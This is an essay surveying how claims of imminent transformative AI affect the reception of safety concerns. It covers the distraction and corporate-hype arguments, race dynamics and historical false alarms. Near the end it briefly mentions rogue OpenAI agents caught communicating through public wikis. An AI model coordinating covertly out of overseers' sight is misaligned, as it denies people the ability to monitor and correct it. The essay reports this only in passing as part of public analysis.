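# How public claims of imminent transformative AI affect the reception of AI safety concerns

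## What claims of imminent transformation say, and whom they reach

An imminence claim is a public statement that AI will transform society within a few years. Company leaders, researchers and campaigners all make such claims. *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, which opens a volume of papers from a September 2025 conference, notes that the heads of the leading AI companies speak of years rather than decades, and that some expect AI to match human intelligence in less than five years. People who work on AI safety, which aims to keep AI from doing serious harm, disagree about whether these claims help them. The claims may get more people to listen to safety concerns, but they may also make those concerns sound like science fiction or take attention that existing problems need.

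### What the words mean

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. They had heard a lot about a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase usually used for a much smaller change. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars. So a listener who agrees that AI "will be transformative" may be thinking of a change about as large as the one smartphones brought.

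Specialists also use the term "transformative AI" loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four published definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. One covers any advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, and another covers everything between AI that performs a narrow task and superintelligence.

LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out that the term is defined by AI's effects, while the other two common terms are defined by its abilities. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Definitions of these terms also vary, which affects when people expect each to arrive. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the range and skill of a well-educated adult, measured with adapted human intelligence tests. According to *Definitional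 alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems of 2025 did not meet that standard because, despite their wide knowledge, they had serious gaps, notably in storing long-term memories. Other forecasters require AI to match the top human experts in virtually every field, a standard that should lead them to expect AGI later. Even within one organisation, the wording can differ. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, describes superintelligence in one place as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks and in another as doing so on "most".

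A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. Existential risk is the risk that AI kills humanity or permanently takes away its control over its own future. Current harms are those that AI already causes, or that people say it causes: bias, misinformation, job loss, harm to children, energy use.

The claims have substance even though their terms are loose. AI is advancing very fast at the end of 2026. Morris (2026), in *VET*, cites AI solutions to longstanding problems in mathematics, and a model called Mythos that Anthropic held back because it could find so many critical security flaws. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that progress had run at roughly 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and others had published in April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's speed, AI would be so useful by mid-2027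 that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It is less clear how much AI already speeds up those engineers. Anthropic's staff estimated a speedup of about 4 times in April 2026, and Kokotajlo guesses 2 times. A study by the evaluation group METR found 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks that range is too low.

### Promises and warnings

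In November 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised that people would see "real significant strides" in curing diseases over the next 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026). Two months earlier Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting AI to do what people intend) at Anthropic, had written a warning that AI could kill all humans, putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Stanciuc (2026) quotes the warning in full in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

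Promises and warnings about AI share most of their content. Morris sorts public talk about AI by whether the speaker thinks AI is good or bad, how capable the speaker thinks it is, and how fast the speaker expects it to progress and spread. Promises and warnings differ only on whether AI is good or bad. Both predict that AI will soon become extremely capable. People who disagree with both think AI is weak or expect it to spread slowly, as electricity did. A frightening account of AI can therefore lead people to trust it too much, as Morris also notes, because they learn from it that AI works well.

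The same person often predicts both great benefits and serious dangers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad the risks could be. Two weeks after Hubinger's post, Amodei was predicting that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, as Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made both kinds of claim in a single podcast in December 2026. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that he predicted nanobots and a cure for the common cold, then said that governments will have to limit how far AI's intelligence may run ahead of people's. It therefore works better to classify statements as optimistic or pessimistic than to classify the people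 who make them.

### The parts of a claim

A full claim of imminent transformation has five parts: what will happen, by when, how likely it is, who says so, and what people should do about it. An audience can accept any of these and reject the others.

Hubinger's post is a good example. He is a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, which is building the technology, and he put the probability of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He said little about what to do, except that Anthropic was trying its best and did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. They agreed about the danger, but Hubinger stayed in his job, while Coxon left the industry and said that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

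Others objected to the number. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people will take "10%" from someone with Hubinger's title as an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. A reader could fully share this objection to the probability and the authority behind it and still think the danger deserves a great deal of work.

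People can also support a policy on superintelligence without accepting a forecast of when it will arrive. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 71,390 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe, and strong public support. A preamble mentions that companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, but the demand itself contains no date or probability, so someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away could consistently sign it. The number of signatures is therefore evidence of support for the policy, but little evidence of how many people believe in short timelines. Morris describes a similar confusion over a 2023 statement on extinction risk: some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, while headlines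 suggested that credible authorities thought extinction might be near.

The date and likelihood in a forecast are especially easy to confuse. One forecaster might say that AGI is 20% likely within five years, and another that it will arrive by 2027. If five years pass without AGI, the second forecaster was wrong, but the result is consistent with the first forecast, which gave it an 80% chance. A single outcome can hardly test a forecast like the first, however. Judging a forecaster who gives probabilities requires a long list of their forecasts and a count of how many came true, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that experts have no such record for AGI.

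*AI 2027* shows how a probability forecast becomes a single date. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027. The median, the point by which the chance reaches 50%, is the end of 2030. The same forecast also implies an 80% chance that AGI will *not* arrive in 2027.

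When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's mode was 2027, but his median had moved to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, "and because it would be annoying to change". The following January, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said that several newspapers had wrongly implied the group was confident of 2027. Some had also compared the old mode with a new median, which makes a forecast appear to slip further than it has. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. These objections are fair, though the group should have expected people to remember the year in its title.

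Stating the odds as a number might help. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019), in *When unlikely outcomes occur*, found that forecasters lost the least credibility over an apparently mistaken prediction when they had given it as a number, whether a single figure or a range. But those experiments concerned events that the forecaster had called unlikely and that then happened, whereas a claim of imminence usually fails because the predicted event doesn't happen. People can also react inconsistently to precision. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes an early experiment in which people found a narrow estimate more believable than a wide one, but also chose the narrow one when asked which they would be more sceptical about.

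### Three audiences

The public mostly sees these claims in headlines and social media posts. CBS News put Hubinger's figure in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Hopkins's newsletter piece, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026), reports that Coxon's resignation post had 104 million views, though a view does not show that someone read the post.

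Policymakers get longer versions, often from the forecasters in person. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. Policymakers can also ignore the claims. Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, read eight documents in which the World Health Organization tried to anticipate new technology. Talk of superintelligence or sweeping transformation was rare and appeared in introductions, where it added urgency. The rest dealt with particular medical uses and with problems such as poor data and bias.

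Experts are both an audience for these claims and a source of them. They include the people who build AI, as well as economists and critics who study it from outside. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, roughly machines that outdo people at every task, by 2047. That is much later than "a few years", though the survey is now old for such a fast-moving field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that different wordings of such questions produce substantially different answers, so statements about what "experts expect" need some care.

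### What studies measure

Researchers can measure several effects of a claim on its audience. Belief is whether people think the predicted event will happen, and when. Worry is how much it troubles them. Salience is how high AI ranks among the problems they consider important, which is different from what they say when asked about AI directly. Researchers can also measure trust in the speaker, support for a policy, and actions such as voting, donating, changing jobs or passing a law. Good studies measure these outcomes separately. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on the dangers of superintelligence, with separate questions about how large people thought the risk was, how confident they were, and how much priority it deserved.

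The outcomes can change separately because they depend on different things. Salience is a ranking, so worry about AI can rise without changing its rank if people grow just as worried about prices. Someone can believe a company's warning and trust the company less for having built the thing it warns about. Acting on a concern takes effort or sacrifice that supporting a law in a poll does not. In an extreme case, Coxon says his former colleagues see the hazards clearly but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Governments can face the same problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that rising fear of losing control makes a moratorium more attractive to states, but concedes that greater concern does not necessarily change policy.

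Campaigners' figures can present one outcome as another. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports a US poll in which 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development and 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which would include people with no opinion. The 64% is the relevant figure for superintelligence. Surveys can also understate how much AI matters to the public. The biggest miss in *AI 2027*, by its forecasters' own reckoning, was a prediction about public salience. The survey they had chosen to track showed no rise, although they think AI plainly matters more to people than it did a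 year ago, and wonder whether they picked the wrong measure.

Claims that transformative AI is imminent might affect attention to AI's dangers in four ways. Talk of future catastrophe could distract people from current harms. Or it could mobilise them, by raising concern about AI generally, including its current harms, and building support for rules. If predicted dates passed quietly, the people who named them could lose credibility and others could stop listening to them, which psychologists call the false-alarm or cry-wolf effect. Complacency would come mainly from promises, because people who expect AI to cure diseases and fix the economy within a few years may see less reason to work on those problems now, or to limit AI.

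## The arguments that such claims distract from, or build, concern about AI

### Distraction

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Within weeks *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna, who studies the labour behind AI systems, and the linguist Emily Bender made the same complaint in the *Scientific American* article "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". They listed harms from AI, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. Meanwhile, they said, company executives were meeting President Biden and making toothless voluntary commitments that hinted at an apocalypse.

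Their argument, the distraction hypothesis, goes roughly like this:

1. The public, the press and legislators can attend to only so much at once.
2. Warnings of catastrophe take up some of that attention.
3. Much of it would otherwise have gone to current harms.
4. So current harms get less attention, and people do less about them.

Most of the disagreement is over whether claims about transformative AI take attention away from current harms. A newspaper story about extinction might replace one about biased hiring software, but it might also replace one about petrol prices. Concern about one risk can also increase concern about another. Someone who hears that AI may escape human control could easily become more suspicious of the AI that screened her job application. In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe raised worry about catastrophe without reducing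 worry about immediate harms. Distraction is still more plausible for legislatures and funders than for public opinion, because committee time and research budgets are limited, while a reader can worry about both kinds of harm.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give the most careful analysis of the arguments for the distraction hypothesis. They examine four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention from current harms. They find little support for the hypothesis. California's governor, for example, vetoed a bill on catastrophic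 risk from the largest AI models in 2024 but signed several on deepfakes. They concede that some choices involve a trade-off, since removing bias from training data, for example, helps with discrimination but may do nothing about extinction.

Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so he is not neutral. The paper's examples come mostly from 2023 and 2024, when warnings reached far fewer people than Coxon's resignation post did in September 2026. The paper is a good answer to the *Nature* editorial but a weaker one to the same argument made now.

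Hanna and Bender also dismiss rogue AI as a fantasy and describe language models as machines that produce fluent text without any ability to reason. That description has held up poorly, given that AI has since solved longstanding problems in mathematics. But the distraction hypothesis doesn't depend on whether the future danger is real, because a real danger could also take attention from current harms.

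In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) starts from the rule in risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Extinction is about as bad as a disaster can be, so people may ignore the risk of it from AI only if they have very good grounds for thinking it extremely unlikely. Price thinks the editors of *Nature* had no such grounds.

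Even a very small chance of extinction would be reason for concern. When the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, it killed seven people. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure in 1 launch out of 100,000, while its engineers thought the real figure was nearer 1 in 100. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so even a one-in-a-million chance of it means 8,000 expected deaths. Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Someone who thought Hubinger's 10% was a thousand times too high would still put the risk at 1 in 10,000, which is above that limit.

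An obvious objection is that this rule would forbid almost anything that somebody claimed might end the world. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so astronomically large that even a minuscule chance he is honest seems to oblige you to hand the wallet over. Price answers that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from minuscule and come from leading scientists in the field. That is a fair answer to anyone who trusts those probabilities at all, but Gold, who thinks they have no basis, won't accept it.

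Price makes a strong case that *some* people should work on the risk. He does not show that public warnings are the best way to bring that work about, or that they take no attention away from current harms. On the second point, he says only that regulators will have to deal with both current harms and the future risk, and that decisions made about AI now will limit the options available later. Brauner and Chan go a little further in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, suggesting that fixing AI's present problems could also help prevent the extinction threats.

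Imminence matters here because a big risk may not be urgent. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority? (2023)* pointed out that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that the people who signed the extinction statement did not act as if the threat were close. It argued that if they thought existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres. This was a good reply in 2023, since the statement mentioned no date. Coxon and Hubinger have since given dates, and the companies are still building AI.

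### Corporate interest

Some critics think the distraction is convenient for AI companies, or even deliberate. They argue that people should discount the companies' warnings because the companies gain from the belief that their products could end the world. Critics disagree about what the companies gain.

One suggestion is that frightening claims about AI serve as free advertising. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses an alarming anecdote about GPT-4 from the document OpenAI published to describe the model's testing and failures. OpenAI had left out the human prompts and interventions that helped produce the behaviour. A company might make its own product sound scarier than it is because such stories impress the public as well as frighten it.

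Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, uses the term "criti-hype" for a related habit, in which critics accept a company's account of how powerful its product is, then attack the company for that power. For example, a writer who says that targeted adverts control people's minds has endorsed an advertising firm's sales pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the term to AI. Critics can help a company this way without having a stake in it. Vinsel's argument concerns exaggeration, so it applies only where the company's account of its product is false.

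Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that warnings about existential risk also help AI companies delay regulation. He compares the companies to the cigarette executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. AI companies, in his view, have a better tactic. They talk about a future danger so large that the present ones look small, and then say that only they can handle it. His main evidence is the order of events. In early 2023, European politicians negotiating the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, were talking about discrimination and deepfakes. That March, some technology executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. By September, the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating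 the extinction statement and praising voluntary rules, and a few months later she was pushing to weaken the Act.

This evidence is only suggestive, because ChatGPT had come out in late 2022 and could explain both the warnings and the politicians' new interest. The tobacco comparison also counts somewhat against him. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks, and he sees the AI companies' opposite behaviour as a new and cunning strategy. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies played down their risks too, but they infer that exaggerating a product's dangers is a poor way to avoid regulation, since frightened voters usually want more regulation.

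The suspicion with the widest political support is that warnings lead to rules that favour large firms. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of its regulator. The conservative columnist Erick Erickson, in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. AI regulation might also keep out new competitors. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* reports that in 2023 Altman suggested the US government license those it trusted to train AI models, and that a competitor, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, remarked that licences "are a kinda moat".

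People with otherwise very different views share this worry. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, blames fear of superintelligence for making AI more secretive and more concentrated. On the left, *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI write it. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, complained in a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that people who want regulation to prevent catastrophe have hardly considered how capture might make catastrophe more likely.

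### Alexander's reply

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, says that all these stories are clearly false, and offers three kinds of evidence.

He points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of mostly academic researchers, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and now campaign about the danger. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, but he quit in order to warn people, so his warnings are hard to explain as marketing for Google. Others have risked losing money, as Kokotajlo did with $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI without signing an agreement not to criticise it. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, though one might expect him to issue warnings too if they were simply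 good for business.

Alexander also shows that some company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. In a transcript from October 2013, Amodei debates strategy about superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety. Amodei had no job in technology at the time. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried that organisations would race and neglect safety. This evidence is very hard to reconcile with the idea that he invented the danger to sell Claude.

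His remaining point is that the plot would be "incredibly dumb", because a company that wanted light regulation and happy customers would not tell everyone that its product might kill them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives this some support, observing that when companies say AI could soon become vastly more powerful, people naturally ask why they are racing to build it. Promises of benefits don't seem to work much better. Amodei, whom Willison (2026) quotes, concedes that most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, and thinks the fairest criticism of the companies is that they haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised.

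Alexander has the better argument about sincerity, at least for Amodei and the people who resigned. Even some harsh critics agree that the warnings are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, says that the warnings aren't just marketing and that the people giving them believe what they say, though he sees no reason for anyone else to. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, suspects that the industry has promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that it now believes the myth.

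But a sincere warning can still benefit the person who gives it. A locksmith who rightly believes that burglary is rising may still sell more locks by saying so. Alexander's evidence about what Amodei thought in 2013 doesn't settle whether Anthropic gains from what he says in 2026, or whether the company would say it as loudly if doing so lost it money. Motives also differ within a company. Alexander quotes an account of a 2017 meeting at which an adviser presented a plan for AI labs to cooperate and avoid an arms race, while Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

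Whether leading AI companies would benefit from warnings about AI depends on which rules the warnings lead to. A ban on superintelligence would hurt them badly. A licensing system that costs, say, $50 million a year to comply with might benefit them greatly, because a start-up couldn't afford it. Alexander's reply is therefore weaker against the argument about regulatory capture than against the arguments about advertising and delay. The capture argument also applies even if every executive is honest.

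These arguments don't establish whether AI is dangerous. If tests show that a model can help make a bioweapon, and others can repeat those tests, the company's motives for publishing them don't matter much. Motives matter when people have to take the speaker's word, as most of the public does. Ball is right that journalists reporting on Coxon and Hubinger asked surprisingly little about where their numbers came from.

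### Urgency, races and fatalism

Some people who want to raise the alarm mention dates because governments put off problems that seem distant. The argument is that governments that learn a danger is only a few years away can no longer justify waiting, and so will act to reduce it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, makes the first part of this argument. Some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, governments would have to do years of preparation in much less time, or AGI might arrive before they are ready. RAND calls this "an argument for urgency".

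The argument that claims of imminent transformative AI build concern rests on a weak assumption that urgent action will be protective. RAND notes that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and draw different conclusions because they weigh security and innovation differently. A forecast of AGI by 2029 may lead the official to fund safety tests and the venture capitalist to buy shares.

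Claims that transformative AI is imminent may lead states to race to build it. If two rival governments both believe that superintelligence is three years away and that whoever builds it first will dominate the other, each has a reason to speed up. When one does, the other sees its fears confirmed and speeds up too, and both become less willing to accept safety tests that delay a model by six months. A *Nature* editorial objected in 2023 that doomsday talk encourages nations to compete. Some people in the safety community have criticized their own community on similar grounds. Not long after ChatGPT came out, a commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* observed that the leaders of the race were all companies founded with AI safety in mind, and concluded that the safety community had created the race it feared. The commenter also mentioned a Peking University professor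 who had just urged China to go all-in to beat the United States to AGI.

Whether claims of imminent superintelligence encourage a race depends heavily on what people think the winner would gain. A government that thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever builds it, gains nothing by building it first, and a nearer date should only make it keener on an agreement to stop. But if it thinks superintelligence would bring victory, it has every reason to hurry. Many company leaders say that the technology is both dangerous and decisive, and that good people must therefore get there first. That combination is probably the most likely to start a race, because it gives each side a moral reason to go faster as well as a selfish one. Warnings that don't suggest the winner would benefit seem much less likely to start one.

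Urgency could also make people give up. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared manifestos from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible; and Hanna's Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on current harms. They argue that all three camps treat AI's course as more or less fixed, which leaves people with fewer policies to consider. But they read only one text per camp and didn't ask any readers whether the manifestos had made them fatalistic. Some of their own findings also count against this argument, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international "off switch" and Hanna's institute says that people can refuse harmful systems.

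Alarm might also lead nowhere simply because people don't know what to do with it. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe but complains that science-fiction scenarios mostly convey fear and don't show how to achieve realistic policy changes. Hubinger's post would be an example, since it gives readers almost nothing to support. RAND makes a more practical recommendation, that governments decide in advance how they will respond to particular events, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. A government that plans this way can prepare for transformative AI arriving soon without having to believe that it will, and loses little credibility if the predicted date turns out to be wrong.

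### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Forecasts about a technology can affect how it develops, because the people who build and fund it hear them. Sociologists have studied this effect since at least the early 2000s, in a field called the sociology of expectations. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet show that the product is useful but investors have to keep funding it.

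Applied to AGI, the process would go like this:

1. The head of a company says that AGI is a few years away.
2. Investors who believe it put money in. Some who doubt it do the same, because they are afraid of missing out.
3. The money buys chips and data centres, and attracts researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else.
4. With more of both, the company builds better AI, even if the original forecast was a guess.
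5. The better AI makes the forecast look well founded, and the company raises more money.

RAND gives Moore's law as an example of a forecast with this kind of effect. Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate, and chip companies then planned their research to keep up with his prediction.

A warning can start the process as well as a promise, since investors can take either as a sign that AI will soon be extremely capable. *The Future as Practice* (Alvial-Palavicino, 2015) makes the general point that an uncertain future creates urgency whether people present it as an opportunity or a threat. If this is right, someone who warns that AGI is near in order to slow its development may help attract funding for it.

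Forecasts may also give authority to the people who make them. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* with Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, an essay from the same autumn. In both, the author denies being a prophet but still prophesies, presents AGI as the next step in human history, acknowledges risks within a generally hopeful story, and implies that companies like his are essential without mentioning that they are businesses. Barkett thinks two competitors would normally try to sound different, so the resemblance probably comes from their shared position. That is plausible, but two essays are a small sample, and Barkett acknowledges that the method cannot show whether the essays persuaded readers.

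Promises can help fulfil themselves by attracting money, but money can't buy a result that nature doesn't allow. Nik Brown, writing about biotechnology, describes researchers thrown back and forth between cycles of hype and disappointment, which would be unlikely if promises reliably fulfilled themselves. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) suggests that AGI might escape the disappointment because its promises are so grand and so far off that nobody can check them, which he calls "deep hype". This explanation fits talk of humanity's destiny among the stars quite well, but it fits claims that AGI is imminent badly, because anyone can check in 2029 whether something predicted by 2028 has happened. A vague definition of AGI still leaves some room to dispute whether a prediction failed.

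It is also hard to show that the forecasts drive investment. Swoboda and colleagues report that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of existential risk was growing. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. Investors had seen a product that worked. AI companies now have much more to show investors, so forecasts should matter less than Brown and Michael's account of untested technologies would suggest.

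Warnings can also help prevent the catastrophe they predict, by bringing money and researchers into AI safety. If that work succeeds, the people who gave the warnings will look as if they had been wrong.

### How to tell which argument is right

These arguments are compatible. A single warning could make voters more concerned about every kind of AI harm, help a company get a convenient law, and attract investors. But the arguments lead to different expectations about what happens after a burst of warnings.

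| Argument | What should follow if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Press coverage, funding and legislative time for current harms fall below what they would have been | They hold steady or rise along with attention to catastrophe |
| Corporate interest | Companies back rules that cost smaller rivals more, and oppose liability and bans | Companies back rules that cost them more than their rivals |
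| Mobilisation | People who hear a near date do more to reduce the danger than people who hear a distant one | The date makes no difference, or the extra effort goes into building AI faster |
| Expectations | Money and staff move after a forecast, before any new AI ability appears | Money and staff follow new products and ignore forecasts |

Researchers testing whether these claims distract from current harms should measure the amount of coverage those harms get as well as their share of it. If articles about current harms rise from 100 to 150 a month while articles about extinction rise from 10 to 150, the share about current harms falls from 91% to 50%, even though their number has grown by half. A critic could accurately report the fall in share while a campaigner accurately reported the rise in number.

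The bigger difficulty is that warnings tend to come when AI has just improved, so it is hard to know whether people are reacting to the warning or the improvement. Coxon's resignation helps to separate the two. Ball found it odd that the post caused such a stir, since a junior researcher was repeating claims that others had made for years. A very large audience therefore heard a warning without learning much new about what AI can do, so changes in opinion or coverage just afterwards are more likely than usual to come from the warning itself. It isn't a clean test, though, because only days earlier Willison was writing about rogue OpenAI agents that had been caught communicating through public wikis.

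## Past predictions of imminent AI and what false alarms do to trust

Scientists have predicted since the 1950s that machines would soon match people, and many of the dates they gave passed long ago. The record of what happened to these forecasters and their field afterwards is often more complicated than the stories AI researchers now tell about it.

### The perceptron and Herbert Simon

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, invented the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network that learned to sort images. On 7 July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research held a press conference about it. The next day the New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence. A second article that week was headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of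 Machine Learning*.

The program shown at the press conference ran on an ordinary IBM computer. Rosenblatt's team later built a dedicated machine, the Mark I, in which small motors turned dials whenever it gave a wrong answer. According to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), the Mark I told squares from circles 99.8% of the time and could distinguish the letters X and E after 20 examples. This was an achievement for its time, but the machine was nowhere near conscious.

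Rosenblatt was less consistent than his admirers or critics suggest. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025), in *Perceptron*, quote his 1960 description of networks with properties like those of biological neurons, "but not necessarily better". But according to IISc's *The Perceptron*, he also thought the perceptron would come closer to resembling the human brain than any other technology.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who studied the perceptron controversy in the 1990s, found that many researchers had left neural networks before Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their 1969 book on perceptrons. The book proved that the simplest perceptrons could not perform certain basic tasks. Olazaran therefore thought the popular account, in which the hype provoked a backlash and funding for neural networks dried up after the book, was too simple. Nobody seems to have measured what the public thought.

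Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, made predictions that are easier to check. In a 1957 speech he said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. His critics, notably the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, quoted his forecasts against him for decades. Simon still won the Turing Award in 1975 and the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978, so the missed dates evidently did not ruin his standing among experts, who had much other work to judge him by.

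### The Triple Revolution

The best early example of a warning, rather than a promise, concerned jobs. On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of writers, academics and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that cybernation would let industry produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer workers, so the government should guarantee everyone an income. It warned that without such drastic changes the country would fall into "unprecedented economic and social disorder".

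Five months later Johnson signed a law creating a national commission on automation. The idea was already in circulation when the memorandum was written, since the memorandum includes praise for the "new commissions" on economic dislocation and automation, so the law was not necessarily a response to it. Politicians had worried about automation for years. In the 1961 speech in which he proposed a Moon landing, President Kennedy also asked for money to retrain workers whose skills automation had made obsolete (Conversable Economist, 2014).

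*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, blamed high unemployment mainly on weak demand and concluded that technology eliminates jobs, not work. Only two of the commission's fourteen members were economists. An essay in The New York Review of Books said the commission's job was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Falling unemployment helped the commission's case. The rate was about 5% when Johnson signed the law creating the commission and below 4% when the report came out.

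The commission rejected the memorandum's forecast but kept much of its concern. It recommended public jobs for people who could not find work and a minimum income for families, which was not far from the memorandum's proposals. The memorandum's language also lasted. *A Warning from the Past* (2015) connects it with a sermon Martin Luther King Jr. gave four days before his assassination in 1968, in which he warned against sleeping through a great revolution. Even a critic who called the memorandum's thesis a fantasy, in Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*, thought it plausible enough to change many people's minds.

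### The Lighthill report

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. People who cite the quote as the classic failed forecast rarely mention his denial.

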